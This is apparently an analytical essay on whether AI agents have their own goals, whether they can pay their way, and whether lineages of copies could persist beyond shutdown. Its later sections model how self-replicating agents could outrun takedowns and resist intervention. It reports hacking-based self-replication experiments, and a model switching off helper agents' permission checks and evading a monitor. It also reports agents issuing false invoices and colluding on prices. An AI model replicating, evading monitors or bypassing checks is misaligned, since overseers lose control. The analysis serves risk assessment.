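Developers presumably want a model to care about security. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the much bolder claim that models have whole systems of values that nobody intended. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and made them pick one of each pair. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

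Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap into a probability. If x is one unit better on average and both spreads are one unit, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Preferences are coherent, in this sense, if one set of such numbers predicts choices that the researchers held back.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, which matters for whether people could correct a mistaken goal. Mazeika and colleagues add that this doesn't show that current models actively resist such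 changes.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice produced the result. They asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in eleven countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and it chose the middle every time. When they removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. The model may have learned to answer sensitive questions neutrally, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it may deny favouring any nationality if asked outright. Still, it is hard to call a preference an aim if it disappears when the model can decline to choose.

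A model's preferences also depend partly on the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models ranked 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall order changed little between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Yet on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, for two when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

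The least capable of the five models was also the least sensitive to context, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but more capable models may be more consistent within one setting and adjust more between settings. That would reconcile these results with those of Mazeika and colleagues. It would also mean that a safety test in one setting would be weak evidence about an agent that moves between lines of work.

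A model could have stable preferences that don't affect what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of held-back choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. Judges who didn't know the outcomes compared entries written for an outcome the model ranked highly with entries written for one it ranked low. The entries for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, their entries won 76.8% of comparisons. The models did worse work when the prize was plainly harmful, so they were not ignoring the sponsor. However, the experiment measured only writing quality,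 and a preference might affect which tasks an agent takes on without affecting how well it does them.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks, one twice as long as the other, and then do the one they chose. The models were more likely to pick the shorter option when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, and the difference was larger in more capable models. When free to write anything, the models produced abstract musings, and nearly all of them preferred questions that invited such musings to real questions from Quora.

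Wang and colleagues argue that training for helpfulness cannot easily explain these tastes, since users want help with tedious work. They had no access to the models from before assistant training, so they could not tell where the tastes came from. The models may have absorbed them from human writing. These findings are the best evidence so far that models have preferences nobody intended, but the preferences are modest. With free time, a web browser and a command line, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to draw fractals and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. The sessions lasted at most ten turns, too short to reveal any long-term project.

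### Frankfurt's test: endorsing an aim

Even a stable, unintended preference might not be fully an agent's own. A person can have a craving for years and still regard it as an affliction. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based his account of desire on such cases in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971).

Frankfurt's argument starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Frankfurt called the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition. A creature without any second-order volitions, which he called a wanton, does not care which of its desires moves it. He imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and feels, when he gives in, that a force other than his own has moved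 him. The other is a wanton and has never cared which of his desires moves him. Frankfurt concluded that people make a desire their own by wanting it to move them.

An AI agent could therefore make an assigned goal its own, if it wanted that goal to govern its actions. Any language model can write that it endorses its goal, but Frankfurt's account also requires the endorsement to have some authority over what the agent does. The drift experiments give little sign of this. When Arike and colleagues asked their agents at the end of a run to state their goal, those that had drifted tended to give the new one. Their statements seem to have followed their behaviour instead of guiding it. Some of Menon and colleagues' agents identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it, which makes them look a little like the unwilling addict. But copying an earlier pattern would explain this failure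 without any inner conflict.

The usual objection to Frankfurt is that someone could implant the endorsement as well. Alfred Mele gave a well-known example in *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher who works all day because of values she developed herself. Beth is more easygoing, until her dean secretly has her brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now wants to work all day and, when she reflects, wants that desire to move her. She meets Frankfurt's condition as fully as Ann does, yet the values don't seem to be hers. If they aren't, endorsement is not enough, and it also matters how a person came to endorse the desire. Frankfurt kept his theory. He later wrote that if a manipulator gives people a new character, they are still responsible for what they do as a result.

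AI developers are in the manipulator's position from the start, because training shapes both what a model pursues and what it writes when asked to reflect. The difference is that brainwashing overrode Beth's existing values, while a new model has none to override. Someone who thinks Beth was wronged because she lost her earlier values can therefore accept that a trained agent could own its goals, but someone who objects to one party designing another's whole character would reject this, even if the agent sincerely endorsed its goals.

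### The enactive test: having something at stake

A bacterium cannot reflect on anything, but things can still go well or badly for it. The enactive approach in philosophy and cognitive science starts there, and traces goals to the activity by which living things keep themselves going. Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out its conditions for agency in *Defining Agency* (2009). Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

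1. An agent must be an individual that sets itself apart from its surroundings through its own activity, as a cell does by building its membrane.
2. It must be a source of its interactions with those surroundings, and not just something they push around.
3. It must regulate those interactions according to a norm, so that it can succeed or fail.
4. The norm must arise from the system itself. A thermostat can fail to keep a room at 20 degrees, but somebody else chose the temperature. A bacterium that fails to find sugar fails by its own standard, because without food the processes that make up the bacterium stop.

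Barandiaran and Lola Almendros applied these conditions to language models in *Transforming Agency* (2024) and concluded that the models fall short. A language model is not the product of its own activity, and a conversation does not directly affect it. It generates no norms of its own. It is also only partly the source of its interactions, because it responds only when someone writes to it.

An automaton looks like a better candidate than a chatbot. It mostly meets the second condition, because it acts without waiting for a user and economises as its balance falls, much as a hungry animal conserves energy. It has more trouble with the first and last conditions. A starving bacterium loses the structure that feeds it, whereas the code of an automaton that runs out of money can sit intact on a disk, and anyone who tops up the balance can start it again. The automaton stops because of a hosting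 company's billing rule, which the company could waive. It also doesn't make its own parts, since other people trained its model and built its computers.

A defender could reply that animals don't make their own oxygen, and that buying what you need is one way of getting it. This reply becomes stronger as an agent takes over more of its own upkeep. A Level 4 agent that rented its machines, installed its copies and rewrote its code would be producing much of its own organisation, though it would probably still depend on a model that someone else had trained. Chai and Railton avoid drawing a sharp line by treating agency as a matter of degree, with separate scales for capacities such as planning, learning and autonomy. They would credit even a robot vacuum cleaner with a little agency.

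The norm is the harder condition to meet. Conway Research tells its automatons that they must pay to exist, so their concern with survival was set from outside, like a thermostat's target of 20 degrees. An experimenter could delete every mention of survival from the instructions and see whether the agent still maintained its balance. Even if it did, the result would be ambiguous, because the agent might be paying its bills only to keep running until it finishes some other task, or because it descends from copies that happened to pay theirs.

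## Paying its own way

An automaton that runs out of money stops, so an agent that supports itself has to earn at least as much as it spends. Qu and colleagues write this break-even condition as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a day. The terms on the right are its costs over the same period for inference, tools, cloud servers, transactions and retries. Meeting the condition is the threshold for Level 2. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues knew of no comprehensive benchmark that measured revenue and running costs together, and most of the evidence still covers only one or the other.

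### How many jobs it takes

Suppose an agent costs $24 a day to run, or a dollar an hour, which is roughly what Qu and colleagues quote for MiniMax M2.5, a cheap model. If it earns $30 for each job a client accepts, it needs 0.8 accepted jobs a day to break even. It has to attempt 32 jobs a day if clients accept 2.5% of its work, but only 1.6 if they accept half.

This leaves out what each attempt costs. If p is the chance of acceptance, w the pay and c the cost of an attempt, each attempt adds pw − c to the agent's balance on average. At a 2.5% success rate, a $30 job brings in an average of 75 cents per attempt. If an attempt costs a dollar, the agent loses an average of 25 cents each time it tries.

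The 2.5% figure was the best score when the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in late 2025. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects collected from freelancers on Upwork, including 3D models, animations, floor plans and data analysis. The projects had paid a median of $200 and a mean of $632.60. Human experts compared each agent's work with what the freelancer had delivered and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. Of the failures, 45.6% involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work.

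Scores have risen quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026, and by the autumn Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%. At Opus 5.5's rate, an agent doing $30 jobs would need 3.8 attempts a day to cover a running cost of $24 a day, not counting the cost of the attempts themselves, which are expensive. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the spending limits for each project in the July round as $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. The table compares those limits with the average revenue per attempt at each success rate.

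| Model | Success rate | Spending limit per attempt | Average revenue per attempt, $200 projects | Average revenue per attempt, $632.60 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $17 | $53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $32 | $100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | $50, if the July default still applied | $43 | $134 |

None of the three would earn back its limit on a project of median value. On a project of mean value, Opus 4.8 would barely earn it back and Opus 5.5 would make a good profit. Actual returns are probably somewhat better, because the testers chose limits that most attempts would not reach. They also found that success rates did not fall on projects that had taken people longer, so an agent might benefit from taking on bigger jobs.

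Qu and colleagues cite the index as an example of agents completing freelance work on Upwork, but none of these agents had to find a client, and nobody paid them. The projects also exclude any work that requires talking to the client. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks in such benchmarks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could do the whole job.

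An agent also needs to know when its work is good enough to send. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it on older models. The judge later approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted only 6.25%. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. An agent that relied on a similar check would send clients a lot of bad work, and they could refuse to pay and leave bad reviews.

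### Breaking even and still going broke

Covering its costs on average doesn't keep an agent running. Income is uneven, and the agent stops the first time its balance reaches zero. Let m be its average daily surplus (income minus costs), s the standard deviation of that surplus, which measures how much it varies from day to day, and B the money it starts with. The chance that it ever runs out is about

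exp(−2mB/s²)

An agent with an average surplus of $2 a day, a standard deviation of $40 and a reserve of $400 has a 37% chance of going broke at some point. Doubling the reserve to $800 cuts the chance to 14%, because the agent would have to lose $400 and then another $400. Each loss has a 37% chance, and 37% of 37% is about 14%.

The formula assumes that the surplus has the same average and spread every day, that one day's result doesn't affect the next, and that daily changes are small compared with the reserve. It also assumes that nobody tops up the balance and that the agent saves everything it earns. The average surplus must be positive, because otherwise the agent will eventually run out of money however much it starts with.

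An agent's risk of ruin depends on the size of its jobs as well as its average income. Suppose an agent has a $400 reserve, spends $24 every day and earns an average of $26 a day from jobs that arrive at random. If each job pays $30, the standard deviation of its daily income is about $28 and its chance of ruin is 13%. If each job pays $200, the agent gets one about every eight days, the standard deviation rises to $72 and the chance of ruin is 74%. The bigger projects that looked attractive in the table are therefore also riskier for an agent with little money.

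Real agents can fare worse or better than these assumptions imply. A platform that closes an agent's account can end its income overnight, which is much worse than an ordinary run of bad days. But an agent can also spend less when money is short, as an automaton does by switching to a cheaper model. It could even stop running its model for a week and pay only for storage.

Taking profits out also puts an agent at risk of running out of money. Qu and colleagues describe an arrangement in which each agent has a private wallet and, once the balance passes a threshold, sends part of the surplus to a wallet it shares with its developer. If the agent had to send the whole surplus, its reserve could never grow past the threshold, and a long enough run of losses would eventually wipe it out.

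### What agents have earned

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by giving them businesses to run, started with a simulation. In the current version, an agent runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, dealing with suppliers who may cheat it, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, it starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* listed GPT-6 Astra first, with an average final balance of $15,514.70 over five runs, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. The best agent ended with about a quarter of that, but it made money over a long period without help, which is what Level 2 requires.

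Real customers have been harder to profit from. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs began Project Vend, in which a Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model found suppliers and took requests, but it also gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one and sold metal cubes at a loss. The first phase lost money. The second went better, but IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the team introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and extra roles at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which change helped.

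A similar kiosk at the Wall Street Journal started with $1,000. Futurism reports that the AI running it ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The reporters had talked it into giving away its stock. Freysa's players had exploited the same susceptibility to persuasion, which a simulation without human customers only partly tests.

Andon Labs then leased a shop in San Francisco and gave a Claude-based agent called Luna $100,000 to run it. Five months later, $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Some of the difference may have been spent on stock and fittings, but the article says revenue was far below the cost of running the model. Luna employs people to do the physical work, and one of them told IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as though he ran the store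 and the AI had a checklist.

Online businesses are a fairer test of how an agent does on its own, because nobody has to stock shelves for it. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three of the newest models each came up with and started five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and web hosting. The agents could advertise but could not contact strangers directly.

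All fifteen businesses lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, before counting the cost of running the models. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales, including energy reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes, but spent about $2.45 for every dollar it took in. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, because it spent little and sold nothing. Every sale came through Google's advertising. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people, so a large part of its problem was persuading visitors to buy. Three days is a short time to judge a new business, and most human start-ups would also have lost money by then.

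Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) does include the cost of computing. Seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing and had spent about $360 on transactions and $2,800 on inference. Inference alone cost about $133 a day for each agent, more than five times the $24 in the earlier example. One agent sent invoices to strangers for work it had not done, and another was idle for over 40 hours.

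The most favourable figure comes from a developer named Benavides, whose agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or about 10 cents a post. Qu and colleagues, who cite it, give no costs. If the agent cost $24 a day to run, it would have spent $168 and made a small profit, but at $133 a day it would have lost more than $700. It is also hard to tell from one good week how long advertisers or readers would keep paying for posts produced at that rate.

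### Gifts and speculation

The AI systems with the most money got it from sources other than paid work for customers. Truth Terminal had gifts and $GOAT, and Spore.fun's agents had their own memecoins. Their wealth is therefore very weak evidence of whether an agent could cover its costs from week to week.

In the ruin formula, a gift increases B but doesn't change m. If an agent has no income, a gift only delays ruin, though the delay can be long. Andreessen's $50,000 would keep an agent running for more than five years at $24 a day, or for about a year at the rate Bottleneck Labs' agents spent. A donor can therefore keep an agent running well before any agent can earn enough to support itself, and a gift that nobody can take back leaves the donor with no control.

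Income from memecoins lies somewhere in between. A coin can bring in real money while people want to buy it, but an agent that sells a large holding pushes down the price of what remains. Qu and colleagues consider most existing blockchain agents fragile because they rely on this one source of income. Trading other assets avoids that weakness and could count as earning if the agent made a steady profit. But trading profits vary widely from day to day, and a large stake can ruin even an agent with a real advantage in the market.

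### Who controls the account

Companies have made it much easier for agents to spend money. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase created one of the main systems, x402, an open standard for payments between machines. Its name comes from 402, a web status code meaning "Payment Required" that went almost unused for decades. When an agent requests a paid service, the server returns this code with a price and payment details. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin, and sends the request again. The server checks the payment and provides the service. An agent can buy a few cents' worth of data or computing this way without creating an account or subscribing.

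An agent can make payments without controlling the money. *Coinbase for Agents lets AI assistants trade crypto and move money* (Riley, 2026) describes a product that Coinbase launched in June 2026. A customer links an existing Coinbase account to an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT and sets spending limits. The agent can then pay for services and trade, using either a separate portfolio or the customer's main balance. Coinbase describes this as financial autonomy, but the agent is still at Level 1 because the customer supplies the money and can withdraw it.

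Google's Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, also ties payments to a person. The user signs a digital mandate that says what the agent may buy and on what terms, and merchants can check the mandate even if the user is absent during the purchase. Qu and colleagues present both x402 and AP2 as ways for machines to pay without human involvement. That is true when the payment is made, but AP2 records whose authority the agent is using, while x402 requires only a valid payment.

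An agent that holds its own private key can use x402 without acting for a customer. Some suppliers already take cryptocurrency for the things it needs most. Qu and colleagues give the example of OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. They also note that nobody can disable a wallet at the level of the blockchain. But Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can freeze the coins held at a particular address. An agent could avoid that by holding bitcoin, but bitcoin's price moves far more, so the agent's reserve could lose a large part of its value in a bad month while its bills in dollars stayed the same.

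### Competition and narrow niches

Even if agents become good enough to earn a living, they may not be able to keep doing so. In his essay for Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expects some self-sovereign agents to do gig work on sites such as Upwork and to bid the price down until it provides only "subsistence". If a job pays more than it costs an agent to do, people or agents will start more copies, which takes only minutes, compared with the decades it takes to raise and train a human worker. Each new copy can win work by charging a little less, until the price is close to the running cost of the cheapest agent that can do the job.

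An agent that earns only enough to subsist would probably not last. As the price approaches running costs, the margin m approaches zero, and the chance of eventual ruin approaches 100% whatever the reserve. The population of agents might still survive if new ones replace those that fail.

Agents might try to agree to keep prices high. In a simulation reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon undercut it. Human cartels often fail the same way, and an agreement among thousands of anonymous sellers would be even harder to enforce.

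Freelance markets already show some of this pressure, though most of the sellers are people. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that generative-AI and creative-production contracts on Upwork rose 90% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while average pay per contract fell 13%. Entry-level projects of all kinds fell 29.3% in the first half of the year. Many of the clients had started doing small jobs themselves with ChatGPT or another AI tool. An agent selling simple work competes with its own customers, who can rent the same model at the same price, as well as with the other agents Ball's argument covers. More complex work may hold up better, since OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found larger budgets for AI-related projects.

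A self-sovereign agent would also have costs that its competitors do not. It has to build up a reserve, and it may need sealed hardware or spare copies. An ordinary agent needs none of these, and its sponsor can cover a bad month. The self-sovereign agent has one advantage, since no owner has to take a profit. Whether that makes up for the extra costs depends on the line of work.

Qu and colleagues accept that the economics are difficult for now, but reply that an agent could cover its costs by doing one narrow kind of task, or by working only when there is profitable work to do. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks should become profitable.

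Costs vary enormously from task to task. In tests published by Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular tool for building websites, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 58 of 63 coding runs for $75, or about $1.30 for each success. In Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on its maximum setting, solved 40% of 30 app-development tasks for $1,574.90, or about $131 for each success. If an agent could sell work like the first kind for $30 a time, one job a day would cover the $24. If each success cost $131, it would lose about $100 on every job sold at that price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, so an agent would have to choose both its model and its market carefully.

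When work is cheap and easy to do, competitors can enter the niche too. A client who knows that a fix costs $1.30 has little reason to pay $30 for it, and cheaper computing lowers every competitor's costs at once. A niche stays profitable only if something keeps others out, such as a good reputation, regular customers or data that nobody else has. An agent could build a reputation over time, but on a site like Upwork the reputation belongs to an account, which the site can close.

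## Continuing when a machine or account is lost

A Level 3 agent survives the loss of a machine or account because its other copies keep running. Qu and colleagues call the original agent and all its descendants a lineage, and treat persistence as a property of the whole lineage. A lineage can last for years even if each copy lasts less than a month.

### Copying against removal

Qu and colleagues describe persistence as a race between two rates:

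λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The left side is the rate at which new working copies come online, and the right side is the rate at which existing copies disappear. Qu and colleagues mainly have in mind takedowns by platforms and hosting companies, but the right side should also count copies that run out of money, since they disappear too.

A small lineage can die out through bad luck even when this condition holds, so their claim that it persists is too strong. The birth-and-death process, a standard model in population biology, gives the odds. Suppose each copy makes new copies at a rate λ of 1.2 a week and disappears at a rate μ of 1.0 a week, whatever happens to the others. Each copy then has a probability of 1.2/2.2, or about 55%, of making another copy before it disappears, and about 45% of disappearing first.

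Let q be the chance that a lineage starting from one copy eventually dies out. If removal comes first, the lineage ends there. If copying comes first, there are two copies, and the descendants of both have to die out, which has probability q². So

q = μ/(λ + μ) + [λ/(λ + μ)] × q²

The equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = μ/λ. When copying is faster than removal, the chance of extinction starting from one copy is the smaller solution, μ/λ, which here is 1/1.2, or 83%. A lineage that starts with n copies dies out only if the descendants of all n do, so its chance of extinction is (μ/λ)ⁿ. This is about 40% for 5 copies and about 3% for 20.

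At these rates, an average lineage takes about seven weeks to grow from 5 copies to 20. An overseer who notices it seven weeks late has lost most of the chance that it will die out on its own. Late action can still work, but it takes longer. If hosting companies raised the removal rate to 1.3, a lineage of any size would be certain to die out eventually. But a lineage of 1,000 copies would shrink by only about 10% a week and would still have five or six copies, on average, after a year.

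The rates of 1.2 and 1.0 are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a self-sovereign agent. The model also puts no limit on how large a lineage can grow. In practice, copying would slow as the lineage grew, because 20 copies that each cost $24 a day need $480 a day together, and they would compete with one another if they all sold the same service. Spore.fun is the closest thing to real data. All thirteen of its original agent's descendants were gone within five months, so removal far outpaced copying.

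### Failures that copies share

Multiplying 1/1.2 by itself 20 times makes sense only if the copies fail independently, but copies of one agent usually have a lot in common. If they all use the same private model, one company can stop them all. If the company has a 2% chance each week of noticing the lineage and cutting it off, the chance that the lineage lasts a year is at most 0.98⁵², or 35%, whether it has 20 copies or 20,000. More copies might even make detection more likely, because they send the company more requests with the same recognisable pattern.

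A wallet, stablecoin or code flaw that all the copies share creates the same weakness. If a flaw removes 18 of 20 copies, the two survivors have a 69% chance of dying out, compared with 3% for the original 20. The snipers who wiped out an early generation at Spore.fun exploited such a flaw. Copies that differed more would share fewer flaws, but producing useful differences is hard. Qu and colleagues note that agents often break things that used to work when they modify themselves. An agent that sent a bad update to all its copies could end its lineage.

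### The six layers under an agent

Copies can also share the infrastructure beneath them. Hu and Rong divide this into six layers, and they list six properties that make a layer hard for one party to override:

- many machines in many places do the computing;
- the agent alone controls its keys, accounts and funds;
- changing the rules takes the agreement of many participants;
- the agent has enough money to survive the loss of any one provider;
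- nobody can alter the code after its release;
- earlier choices make later changes difficult, a property they call path dependency.

The table sets out what protects each layer, in Hu and Rong's account, and who could nevertheless intervene there.

| Layer | What protects it | Who could still intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Physical: cables, data centres, wireless networks | Many routes with different owners | Governments and the owners of buildings and machines |
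| Internet protocols | Traffic can take another path if one closes | Internet providers, usually on a government's orders |
| Blockchain | Thousands of independent validators (the computers that check transactions) | Validators acting together, and the issuers of coins |
| Decentralised computing network | Independent owners supply the machines, and smart contracts assign the work | Machine owners, and any developers who kept a way in |
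| Sealed hardware | The machine's owner cannot read or change what runs inside | The chip maker, and the owner, who can unplug the machine |
| The agent: model, memory and keys | It runs inside the sealed hardware and holds its own keys | The provider of a private model, and anyone else with a copy of the keys |

Hu and Rong describe an agent's sovereignty as the combined resistance of all these layers, but they also say that the agent is vulnerable to a failure at any of them. The second point matters more for shutdown, because an agent that needs all six layers is only as hard to stop as the weakest one. Extra copies make the agent harder to stop only if they don't all depend on the same weak layer.

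### Whether anybody could intervene

Hu and Rong write that there may be nobody who could obey an order to end such an agent, because of "architectural impossibility". A similar claim about non-AI software has already been tested in practice.

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that obscures where money came from. Nobody, including the people who wrote them, could alter or switch off its core contracts. But Circle froze the USDC held at the sanctioned addresses, and GitHub took down the code. By late that year most new Ethereum blocks came through services that left out Tornado Cash transactions. Ethereum's rules let validators leave transactions out, contrary to Hu and Rong's claim that a validator cannot single out one contract without breaking the protocol's rules. Some validators kept accepting the transactions,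 so users had to wait longer but could still get them through. The contracts were still running when the Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025.

So intervention made Tornado Cash slower and less useful without ending it. An AI agent would be easier to disrupt because it has to keep buying computing power from somebody, while a smart contract needs only the blockchain. Validators can also go further and change the ledger itself when enough of them agree. In 2016 most of the Ethereum community adopted a change that returned money taken from The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts. A minority refused, and their version of the ledger still exists as Ethereum Classic.

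**Chip makers** cannot inspect sealed hardware remotely, as Hu and Rong say, but they can stop vouching for their chips. A chip cannot prove what it is running unless its maker vouches for it, so an agent that would trust its keys only to certified chips would then have fewer machines to move to. This would also affect other customers using the same kind of chip, so a maker would probably not do it to stop one agent.

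**Hosting firms and machine owners** can shut down whatever they host if they know what it is, but sealed hardware makes it hard for them to find out. An owner who cannot see inside can still refuse all sealed work, but would lose the income from it.

**Exchanges** could restrict an agent through the people who rent it machines for cryptocurrency. These owners pay for electricity in ordinary money, so most of them eventually have to sell some of their coins. Exchanges in most large economies must identify their customers, and they can refuse coins they trace to a particular wallet. If they refused coins from the agent's wallet, machine owners would have a good reason not to rent to the agent.

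**Model providers** can cut off an agent that uses a private model, but they cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

None of these parties has to stop the whole lineage. In the worked example, anything that cuts the copying rate from 1.2 to below 1.0 makes extinction certain, even if nobody takes down more copies than before. Hu and Rong suggest that an agent's dependence on funding and computing gives people some leverage, and that several parties acting together might succeed where one would fail. All of these parties need a way to tell which wallets, accounts and machines belong to the agent, because otherwise they can only take measures that also affect everyone else.

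### What tests of copying have found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench in 2025 to measure the abilities an AI model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies and keeping them running, which are the abilities a lineage of copies needs most.

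AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try. The tasks are simplified, and models attempt them separately. If the steps were independent, a model that completed each of four steps 60% of the time would complete all four 13% of the time.

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two studies they considered conflicted. RepliBench was evidence against the ability, and a study by Pan and colleagues was evidence for it. Neither study showed an agent replicating over a long period while finding resources and avoiding detection.

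By the time that review appeared in October 2026, newer models had done much better. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence at once. Agents were told to break into a weakly defended test machine and set up a working AI model there without human help. When runs in which the model refused are excluded, Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the best of the models with published weights each succeeded in 33%.

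The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights are private. They instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, a model with published weights, which succeeded in only 19% of its own first attempts. A chain of copies started by Opus 4.6 would therefore continue as a weaker model. Qwen's success rate was 9% when one of its copies attacked the next machine and 6% at the machine after that, although these targets were different and may have been harder. In a separate demonstration, a smaller Qwen model and its copies spread through three more machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then stopped the experiment.

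Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, concluded that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, disagreed. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, he compares the test machines to "soft jelly" and suggests that even a medium level of monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. His objection is about removal, and nobody in the experiment was looking for the copies or trying to delete them.

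The same gap affects a public simulator that Palisade built from the results. *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, in The Decoder, reports that the simulator shows Opus producing 13,000 copies in twelve hours, assuming an endless supply of equally vulnerable machines. Palisade calls this an upper limit. The experiment is good evidence that copying has become much easier, but Ladish's conclusion also depends on how fast defenders would find and remove the copies. An agent that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it, as it would if it rented, but each machine's owner has a reason to remove the copy.

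### Operating without permission

AI developers now give replication less formal weight when they decide whether to release a model. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2026 safety policy removed it from the list of abilities that trigger ASL-3 safeguards, a set of stricter protections. OpenAI moved it to a research category that does not delay a release. The companies still examine whether agents act without permission. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, for example, assesses the risk of a model copying itself out of the company and of a lasting rogue deployment inside it.

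Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety checks during internal use. In a few, it launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses, which could still mean dozens in every million. All were attempts to finish the user's task, and Anthropic found no long-term plan to escape oversight. In LinuxArena, a test of covert behaviour, Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden task without an AI monitor noticing in 22% of attempts, or 13.9% when it reasoned at length first. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as "low". It raised the rating from "very low" in August after several incidents in cybersecurity tests.

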